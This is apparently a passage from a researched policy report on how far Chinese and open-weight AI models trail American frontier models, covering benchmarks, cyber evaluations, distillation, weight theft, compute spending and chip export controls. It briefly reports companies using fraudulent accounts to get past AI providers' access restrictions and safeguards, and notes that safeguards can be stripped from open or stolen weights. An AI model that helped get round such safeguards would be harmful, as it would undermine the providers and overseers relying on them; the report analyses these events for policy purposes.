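Epoch and CAISI disagree about whether cyber is a weak point for followers. CAISI found GLM-5.2 two months closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reports a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than Epoch had measured for general ability in the spring. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open model that had matched February's closed models but not April's would fall another month behind each month.

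The two kinds of estimate diverged widely for Kimi K3. It was 37 days behind on Artificial Analysis's general index in July 2026. A week after its launch, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The evaluators also gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. It never turned one into an attack that lets the attacker run any code, while the strongest models did so in about 20 cases. Its overall cyber rating is uncertain because it rests on that one benchmark.

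Moonshot's next model did better. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models were level on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was about four months behind when it launched in October and five when Moonshot published its weights. UK AISI concluded that the cyber lag had stayed roughly the same since July, even though the cyber skills of open-weight models had improved a great deal.

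Epoch AI tested visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs from the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, or about 5 points a month. At that pace, a seven-month lag amounts to about 36 points, which could separate a useful assistant from a useless one. The same lag can leave a follower at hardly any disadvantage on a skill that improves slowly.

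### Models that laboratories hold back

Most of these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes public. Epoch AI warns that this may make the lag look too short, because leading closed labs do not always release their best models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Models without public scores cannot appear on Epoch's index.

The lag between two laboratories equals the lag between their public models, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. For example, if the public models are four months apart, and the leader held its model back for four months and the follower for one month, the laboratories are seven months apart.

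Estimates of the same gap can differ because they count from different dates. Epoch AI's data list the publication of OpenAI's o3 on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and its release on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model that scored higher than o3, came out on 27 January 2026, 9.4 months after o3's release and 13.2 months after its announcement. The longer figure assumes that the version OpenAI announced was as capable as the one it released. OpenAI must have had the model for some time before the announcement, so even 13.2 months may be too short, unless Moonshot also held its model back. A government that wants to know how long its companies could pause before rivals catch up needs the date when the leader first had the capability internally, which usually only the company knows.

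Government testers see a little more of some models' capabilities than the public does. For its July assessment, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer layer of safeguards off, so that the models would refuse fewer tasks. The public versions have these safeguards on, so a customer trying the same cyber tasks could find these closed models less capable than the scores suggest. With an open model, users can remove the safeguards themselves.

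## Copying in AI: reproduction, distillation and theft

A follower in AI can copy a leader by rebuilding its method from public information, by training on its model's answers (distillation), or by stealing its model's weights. Rebuilding saves the follower from having to search for a method that works. Distillation can also save compute and data. Theft saves the whole cost of developing one model, but the thief still has to learn how to build the next one.

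### How long reproduction took

The table gives four dated cases. The compute comparisons for AlphaFold 2 and o1 come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and those for GPT-4 use Epoch's estimate of what OpenAI spent on it.

| Original | Follower | Delay | Follower's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 16 months | Almost twice GPT-4's |
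| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 21 months | Less than a fifth of GPT-4's |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | 7 months | About half of AlphaFold 2's |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Perhaps a tenth of o1's |

OpenAI published GPT-4's test scores but withheld its size, training data, hardware and compute. Rivals already knew the general approach, so they mainly had to gather enough chips and data and learn to run training at that scale. Google announced a model with comparable scores, Gemini Ultra, after nine months, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus after twelve. Meta's Llama used more compute than GPT-4, so knowing that the goal was reachable saved Meta little compute. DeepSeek-V3 needed far less, but training methods had improved for everyone by then, so copying explains only part of the reduction.

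AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. DeepMind showed its results at a competition in November 2020 but described the design only in outline, so academics at the University of Washington had to work out the detailed architecture and training method themselves. They published their system, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day that DeepMind published its full paper. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on the competition's measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. It was trained for four weeks on 64 chips. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute this took relies on an assumption about how fully the chips were used, so the two systems may have needed similar amounts.

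When OpenAI released o1-preview, it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach the model to reason at length before answering. It hid the model's reasoning and the training details, so DeepSeek had to find out which rewards worked. DeepSeek settled on a fairly simple scheme that rewarded answers a computer could check. Epoch's figure for o1's compute is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o.

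DeepSeek may not have been the fastest to reproduce o1. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had done so within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic did not release its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until February 2025, so the gap between public releases may be several months longer than the time it took to reproduce the capability.

The o1 method spread quickly in part because developers could apply it to models they already had, as DeepSeek did when it built R1 on V3. Reaching GPT-4's level required a new, very large training run, which took even rich companies most of a year. Like the weapons records, the table leaves out teams that tried and failed.

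### How knowledge reaches rivals

Published papers are the easiest to trace of the ways knowledge spreads between laboratories. Researchers also carry knowledge when they change jobs, as some did when they left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, and they talk to friends at other laboratories. News that something works can be enough to make rivals put great effort into it, as the bombing of Hiroshima did for the Soviet Union.

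Epoch AI doubts that these channels favor followers much. Leaders also read followers' papers and can hire their staff. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could pick up the leaders' findings. One economic study found that when other firms in a field raise their research spending by 10 percent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3 percent, a useful but small gain.

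Training also takes time. If a follower learned every detail of a new model on the day it came out and immediately started a three-month training run, the frontier would gain 3.5 points on Epoch's index before the run ended, at its long-run pace of 14 points a year. A follower can avoid this delay only if it already has a suitable model to improve, as DeepSeek did, or if it learns of the method before the leader's release.

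### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at repairing software. It collects thousands of faulty programs and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, which returns repaired versions, often with explanations. The developer discards answers that fail a check, such as running the program's tests. It then trains its own model, the student, on the remaining questions and answers, adjusting the student's weights to make it more likely to answer as the teacher did.

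A student model avoids trial and error that its teacher has already done. A model that learns alone may need dozens of attempts at a hard problem before one succeeds, and every attempt uses compute. Distillation in the strict sense trains the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word. These contain more information than the finished text, but outsiders normally see only the text.

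*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes other ways to use a teacher model. The teacher can invent new exercises, remove errors from a follower's training data, or grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most on long tasks. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether a model has correctly converted a large piece of software to another programming language takes a very capable grader.

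Developers routinely distill their own models. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distillation, and the Allen Institute for AI used it openly for its Olmo 3 models. The controversy is about companies that secretly distill another developer's model in violation of its terms of service.

### What distillation saves

The clearest public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table shows results compiled by Epoch AI. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions with four answer choices. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each word it produces.

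| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95 percent of its teacher's score on MATH but only about 70 percent on the other two tests. The smallest student scored only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing on GPQA. The apparent saving in compute therefore depends on the test. By Epoch's comparison, distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given GPQA score severalfold, and a given MATH score at least a hundredfold.

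Broader tests suggest a smaller saving. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, the word fragments that models process. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it can account for at most that sixfold saving. GPT-5 probably has several times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, but people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can save several times the compute across a broad range of skills, though probably not ten times. This estimate is little more than an informed guess, because using fewer tokens or parameters does not translate directly into using less compute.

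Distillation does not need much data. The smaller models distilled from R1 were trained on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

Nobody outside the Chinese laboratories has measured how much time distillation saved them. CNAS says a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the teacher model's answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores cannot settle the question. Chinese models do better on software and science tests than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that their developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy, or that they concentrated on the skills that sell. CNAS nonetheless argues that distillation must be helping, because well-run companies would not otherwise put so much effort into it. That effort shows that the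 companies expect a benefit, but not how much time they save.

### Where distillation stops helping

A student much smaller than its teacher loses breadth, as the Qwen results show, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept the full range of its teacher's skills. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. According to ASIS International, even the White House memo that condemned Chinese distillation in April 2026 described the resulting products as appearing to perform comparably on select benchmarks.

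Distillation also cannot replace reinforcement learning. Epoch cites Nathan Lambert's point that a model generally learns to reason across many kinds of task through its own trial and error. A follower still has to build the practice environments, write the checks that grade the model's attempts, and pay for those attempts, although a strong teacher model can help with the environments and checks.

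The teacher's owner can also withhold access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which are not available to the public. Z.ai tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Its next release, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cyber by Epoch's measure. This is consistent with a weaker teacher leaving a larger gap, though one case is not enough to prove it.

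Withholding also has limits. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that it is hard to stop laboratories from buying records of other people's conversations with a model. Once one developer has distilled a model and published the weights of its own, others can distill from the published model.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to a US House of Representatives committee accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models to free-ride on American work, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. According to The News International, OpenAI said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million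 exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, account data that matched the profiles of senior staff, and information from other firms.

Anthropic's September report named seven companies. In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had put Alibaba's total at 28 million responses, well below the later count.

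| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |
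| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

These counts are a poor guide to how much each company learned. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, so some of the traffic served customers as well as training. In one ten-day period, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. SenseTime bought its transcripts from dealers.

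The February figures also show how easily such numbers are overstated when repeated. CNAS wrote that the tokens in those exchanges, even divided among the three companies, exceeded the dataset used to refine R1 by orders of magnitude. An equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times that dataset, but DeepSeek accounted for only 1 percent of the exchanges, so its share would have been smaller than the dataset.

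In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said it had significantly shortened their development time. The advisory gives no figure for the time saved, and some of its dates are puzzling. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

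The advisory also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot launched the model 37 days after Fable 5 came out, which would hardly have been enough time to pre-train a large model on that data, though the data could have helped with the last stages of training. Anthropic's report of the same month mentions Fable in only one distillation case, Z.ai's.

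On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot as well, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence that people linked to Moonshot were responsible.

### Replies and interests

TechInformed found that none of the three laboratories accused in February had replied publicly, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime later appeared on Anthropic's list.

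Independent researchers raised a more substantial objection after US officials accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property for Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence of distillation and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. However, a model can contain both original work and copied skills, so evidence of innovation does not rule out distillation.

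The accusers, Anthropic and OpenAI, compete with these companies for customers and stood to gain from being believed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, asked for tighter chip controls and a law declaring distillation attacks illegal, measures that Anthropic said might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic also used distillation to defend the chip controls against critics who could cite DeepSeek as proof that they were failing. In February it had argued that, because of distillation, the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress should not count as evidence of failure.

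These interests are a reason to want independent evidence, and a little exists. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who urged Chinese AI companies to break free from "their reliance on shortcuts". Mahmood, a policy analyst who testified to the House in April, noted that DeepSeek itself had described using external data to improve R1. Epoch AI reports that studies of which phrases different models overuse suggest DeepSeek switched from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models to those of Google's. But Epoch has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models. Fortune (2026) described the dispute as part of a long debate about the line between fraud and standard practice.

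Chinese laboratories therefore seem very likely to have done some distillation. The claim that they could not have kept up without it is much less certain, because it depends on how much distillation saved them, which nobody has measured.

### What the crackdown may reveal

The US government was slow at first to act against distillation. A House committee unanimously approved a bill against it in April. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to its export blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. China had warned in September that it would take countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

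The American companies acted sooner, with identity checks, software that detects extraction, and models that show only summaries of their reasoning. In November the Commerce Department added a rule on access to computing abroad. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to the companies' measures and the rule together.

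The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The longer gap alone would increase its average lag behind the frontier. If each major release arrives four months behind the frontier and the lag grows daily until the next one, the average lag is seven months over a six-month cycle and ten months over a twelve-month cycle.

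A slowdown among Chinese laboratories in 2027 would not show how much distillation had helped them, because the restrictions on chips and on access to American models came at almost the same time. A laboratory that lost access to the models but kept its chips would provide a clearer test.

### Theft of weights and secrets

Developers can lose control of a model's weights quickly. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta had shared access fairly freely, while the leading closed developers guard their weights much more closely. CNAS says that American companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programs to catch disloyal staff, but that distillation gets around both because it needs only a model's answers.

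The best-documented thefts involve secrets other than model weights. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software behind Google's AI data centers while setting up a company in China. In early 2023 an intruder got into a forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, though apparently not into the systems that held its models. Successful thefts of weights could remain secret for years, as Soviet atomic espionage did, so the short public record is weak evidence of how often they happen.

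In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024) identified 38 kinds of attack on model weights and defined five levels of protection. They judged that no AI company could yet withstand a determined operation by the most capable states, and that building such defenses would take years and government help.

Stolen weights are useful sooner than a stolen bomb design, because the Soviet Union still needed plutonium after it had the drawings, whereas a thief with enough chips can run a stolen model at once. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards and train it further. But the weights do not include the training data, the training code, or the record of experiments from which the developer learned what to avoid. A thief who took the best model on its release day would match the frontier at first but, if unable to improve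 the model, would be about seven points behind on Epoch's index six months later.

Open-weight models provide some evidence for this, since anyone can legally download their weights, while a closed model's weights would have to be stolen. DeepSeek-R1 has been available to download since January 2025, but the open models that later set records came from companies with large training operations of their own, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, and not from the many other groups that had the same files.

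Stolen methods don't give the thief a working model, but they can help it build its next one faster if it has the staff and compute to use them. The methods lose value as the frontier advances.

As models do more research, having a model may bring a rival closer to being able to build one. A stolen model would be more useful for distillation because its new owner could see the full output probabilities, which outside users never see. It could also write code and run experiments for its new owner. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop Alibaba's training infrastructure and to study new model designs, as well as distilling from it.

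## Compute, money and export controls

A developer that copies a rival's methods, or even steals its model, still needs chips to build the next model. Compute is therefore the most likely bottleneck for followers in AI, as fissile material is for nuclear programs. A state can't build a bomb without enough uranium or plutonium, but an AI developer with half its rival's compute can still build a model if it runs fewer experiments, trains a smaller model or serves fewer customers. It can also rent chips by the hour and reuse them for its next project.

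### Spending in the United States and China

Anson Ho of Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. OpenAI outspent the two by even more. Yet Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, made the best open model of June 2026, GLM-5.2.

Large cloud companies supply much of the compute that AI developers use, and the table compares what six of them are spending on buildings and equipment. The American figures are one-fourth of each company's planned spending for 2026, as reported by Fortune in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). The Chinese figures are for the third quarter of 2026 and come from Ganglani (2026), *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*.

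| Company | Capital spending per quarter | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $55 billion | About $220 billion planned for 2026 |
| Alphabet | $51 billion | Up to $205 billion planned for 2026 |
| Microsoft | $43 billion | About $170 billion planned for 2026 |
| Meta | $36 billion | Up to $145 billion planned for 2026 |
| Tencent | $12.2 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Alibaba | $7.5 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |

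The four American companies are outspending the two Chinese ones by about nine to one. The ratio is rough because capital spending covers more than AI and the table omits other big spenders, such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Tencent's figure is also unusually high. Its strategy chief, James Mitchell, said advance payments had raised spending in the second and third quarters, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

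Tencent's spending was more than six times its level a year earlier. The Chinese commentator 卫夕指北 (2026) noted in *小微日活3000万* that the company went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash to 13.7 billion yuan of net debt in three months. A company that can spend on this scale is limited more by which chips it can buy than by money. Smaller developers are short of both chips and money. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 because it did not have enough compute to serve them.

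### Why experiments take most of the compute

A developer trains the final version of a model once, but first tries many ideas, most of which fail. Suppose it tests 60 ideas and only five are useful. If each test uses 3 percent as much compute as the final run, the tests together use 1.8 times as much compute as that run. Some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so the developer also has to repeat promising tests at larger sizes.

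The cost of a final training run understates the cost of catching up because it leaves out the compute spent on experiments. A follower that knew which five of 60 ideas worked could skip the other 55 tests. MiniMax and Z.ai evidently cannot skip such tests, since they too spend more compute on experiments than on final runs.

### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold deficit?

Ho considers three ways a company with little compute could make better use of it: inventing more efficient methods, reproducing the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. For each, Ho asks whether it helps followers more than leaders. If a new method halves the compute everyone needs for training, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold.

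A shortage of compute does give followers a reason to invent. A company with small training runs can risk an untested design, while a leader would lose many times more if the design failed. DeepSeek, for example, developed a more efficient way for a model to keep track of earlier text. But testing such ideas takes compute, and some inventions save more in larger models, so leaders gain more from them. Ho notes that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important methods, including reasoning models, and thinks that companies with more compute probably innovate faster.

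Reproducing methods also helps both leaders and followers. Only distillation clearly favors followers, and it probably saves them less than the tenfold in compute they need. Ho concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot fully make up the difference, though a big breakthrough in methods could prove this wrong. Epoch AI does not sell models, so it has less at stake than the companies it compares.

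### Why the lag is months and not years

Whether a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can be only a few months behind depends on how fast the leader's compute grows. Suppose a model's capability depends only on effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for the efficiency of the methods. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the follower has 1/r as much at any moment, then the follower is log r / log g years behind. The table gives the lag for two illustrative growth rates.

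| Follower's deficit in effective compute | Lag if the leader's grows 3-fold a year | Lag if it grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 25 months | 12 months |
| 5-fold | 18 months | 8 months |
| 2-fold | 8 months | 4 months |

A constant compute deficit produces a constant lag, so Ho's account is compatible with followers having stayed months behind since 2023. Ho tentatively suggests that the capability gap has changed little because the overall compute gap has changed little. The size of the lag is harder to explain, because measured lags of four to eight months imply a deficit of about 1.4- to 4.6-fold, depending on the growth rate, which is much less than tenfold.

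The difference may arise partly because the compute gap is smaller in training runs than in total budgets. Compute budgets also cover serving customers, and Anthropic has many more customers than Z.ai. If Anthropic used half its compute for research and Z.ai used 80 percent, a tenfold gap in total compute would mean about a sixfold gap in research compute. Ho found that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models has grown, but not dramatically. That comparison is imperfect because some compute-heavy models, such as xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, were probably inefficient for their size, and there is too little data to compare whole budgets over time.

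Copying accounts for another part. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three to five, a tenfold deficit shrinks to between twofold and just over threefold. At the faster growth rate, that gives a lag of four to six months, close to what researchers have measured. But copying may not be the whole explanation, since analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also credit Chinese laboratories' own efficiency. According to The Business Times, Z.ai claims that its GLM-5.4, released in November with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion.

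Benchmarks may also understate how far followers lag, since open models trail by up to ten months on private tests. At the faster growth rate, a ten-month lag implies an almost sevenfold deficit, so the tests may explain much of the puzzle.

The full effect of the compute gap may not have shown up yet. Ho expects leading American developers soon to have data centers with millions of chips, costing tens of billions of dollars each. These developers can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap may be widening.

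Smaller differences in research compute and copying could alone explain most of the puzzle. But each estimate is rough, and if the leader's effective compute grows only threefold a year, even a follower with half as much should be eight months behind.

### American controls on chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022 and has widened the restrictions at irregular intervals, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the export of some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Companies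 then waited eighteen months to learn what would replace it.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could use American chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in other countries. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said its new rule would stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions this way. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule and made two main changes to the supply of chips.

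Exporters anywhere in the world need a license to supply advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide a large amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already do this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

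A data center may provide up to 12 million units of total processing performance without a license. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

The limit comes to 750,000 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If training runs at a third of the chips' top speed, a company that rented a data center's whole allowance would need about six months to train R1. It would need about five years to train o1, which Epoch roughly guesses took ten times as many operations. The limit is therefore high enough for small experiments but too low for training a frontier model. The rule adds together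 data centers that are linked to work as one, but a company could still run separate experiments in unconnected ones.

### Renting, smuggling and making chips

Overseas compute seems to have mattered a great deal to China's best models. KIberblick cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 percent in November, to $7.19 an hour, and Asian data centers began approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. Both changes would be expected if Chinese demand had been large, though prices can fall for other reasons.

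Smuggling is another source of chips. Nobody publishes accounts of smuggled chips, so estimates of China's compute are uncertain and may be too low. If they are too low, Chinese developers have been less short of compute, and less efficient with it, than they appear.

China also makes its own chips, but not yet enough of them. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that found Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period if Nvidia's grew faster. Chinese factories lack the most advanced circuit-printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

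Chinese chips may be more useful for running models than for training them. Ganglani reported that Mitchell told analysts Tencent could serve its cloud customers with a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. A company can spread customers' requests over many separate machines, but a large training run needs thousands of chips working closely together. If so, controls on the best chips would delay new models more than they would disrupt the use of existing ones.

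### What Chinese executives say about chips

Several Chinese executives have said that a lack of chips holds them back. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and that the company would need longer to train its next Hunyuan model. Tencent has also withdrawn from some prepaid compute contracts, according to 卫夕指北. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected the rule to affect the next year's products and services, and thought cloud revenue growth could slow to 30 to 45 percent before recovering by 2028. He said it was too early to know how the rule would affect Alibaba's Qwen models.

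Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge". The executive dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient.

Lau and Wu's warnings are more credible than boasts would be because both were speaking to investors, who dislike hearing that products will be late. But blaming Washington can also excuse delays that have other causes, and companies that want American chips benefit if the controls appear to do harm. Wu's claim that Alibaba's own T-Head chips could already train very large models needs similar caution, because Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange and has a motive to praise its products.

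In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Wei Sun of the market research company Counterpoint also said that chip curbs were holding back both new models and cloud growth. The newest rule took effect only on November 19, which limits how much it can explain the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, planned for release that month. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American companies' defenses against distillation, and expected the rule to push the release into early 2027 or later.

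### Forecasts of the gap

Past forecasts give little reason for confidence. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when the controls began in October 2022. By July 2026, Chow wrote that the lead had shrunk from months to weeks. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, days after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models. A lead of weeks matches Kimi K3's lag on Artificial Analysis's index but not on Epoch's.

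It is unclear whether the controls failed. The lead shrank while they were in force, but nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would have been without them, or how much compute those developers obtained by renting and smuggling. The original estimate of three years may also have been wrong.

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped distillation. By the simple formula above, that lead corresponds to a tenfold deficit in effective compute. To reach it, American policy would have to remove nearly everything that now helps Chinese developers make up for their lack of chips, including methods they learn from published papers, which neither measure would stop. A smaller increase in the lead seems more likely. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as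 Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic, which would gain from tighter controls, was still pressing for them in July and warning that Chinese rivals were quickly closing the gap.

After the November rule, Ahmed (2026) made a more modest forecast in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, an article on the hardware news site Tom's Hardware, raising the possibility of a lag of up to nine months. This is plausible if losing its overseas compute slows Moonshot to one major release a year, in which case, KIberblick notes, Kimi K4 would not arrive until mid-2027. But nine months would be a large increase only on public benchmarks, since open models are already about that far behind on private ones. The forecast is therefore hard to check unless it specifies the benchmark.

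Others expect the controls to help China eventually. Lau predicted that they would "speed up" the domestic chip industry, because every Chinese company would have to buy from it. In Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026), Lau accepts that the embargo will slow Chinese AI but expects domestic suppliers to catch up. Tencent has an interest in reassuring its shareholders, and the state newspaper China Daily, which reported a record low gap in October, has an interest in presenting the controls as futile.

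Anthropic replies that China was already investing heavily in chips before 2022 and that its companies still cannot match American suppliers. The earlier investment shows that the controls did not start China's effort, but they could still affect it. A ban on foreign chips gives Chinese manufacturers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Wu expects T-Head's production to increase substantially only in 2027 or 2028, so any benefit would come after the controls had slowed at least one generation of models.

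Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the two or three years from April 2026, because Chinese companies cannot quickly replace the chips they are denied. After that, Ho expects the gap to depend on export policy, how easily companies can smuggle or rent chips, and how much the Chinese government spends.

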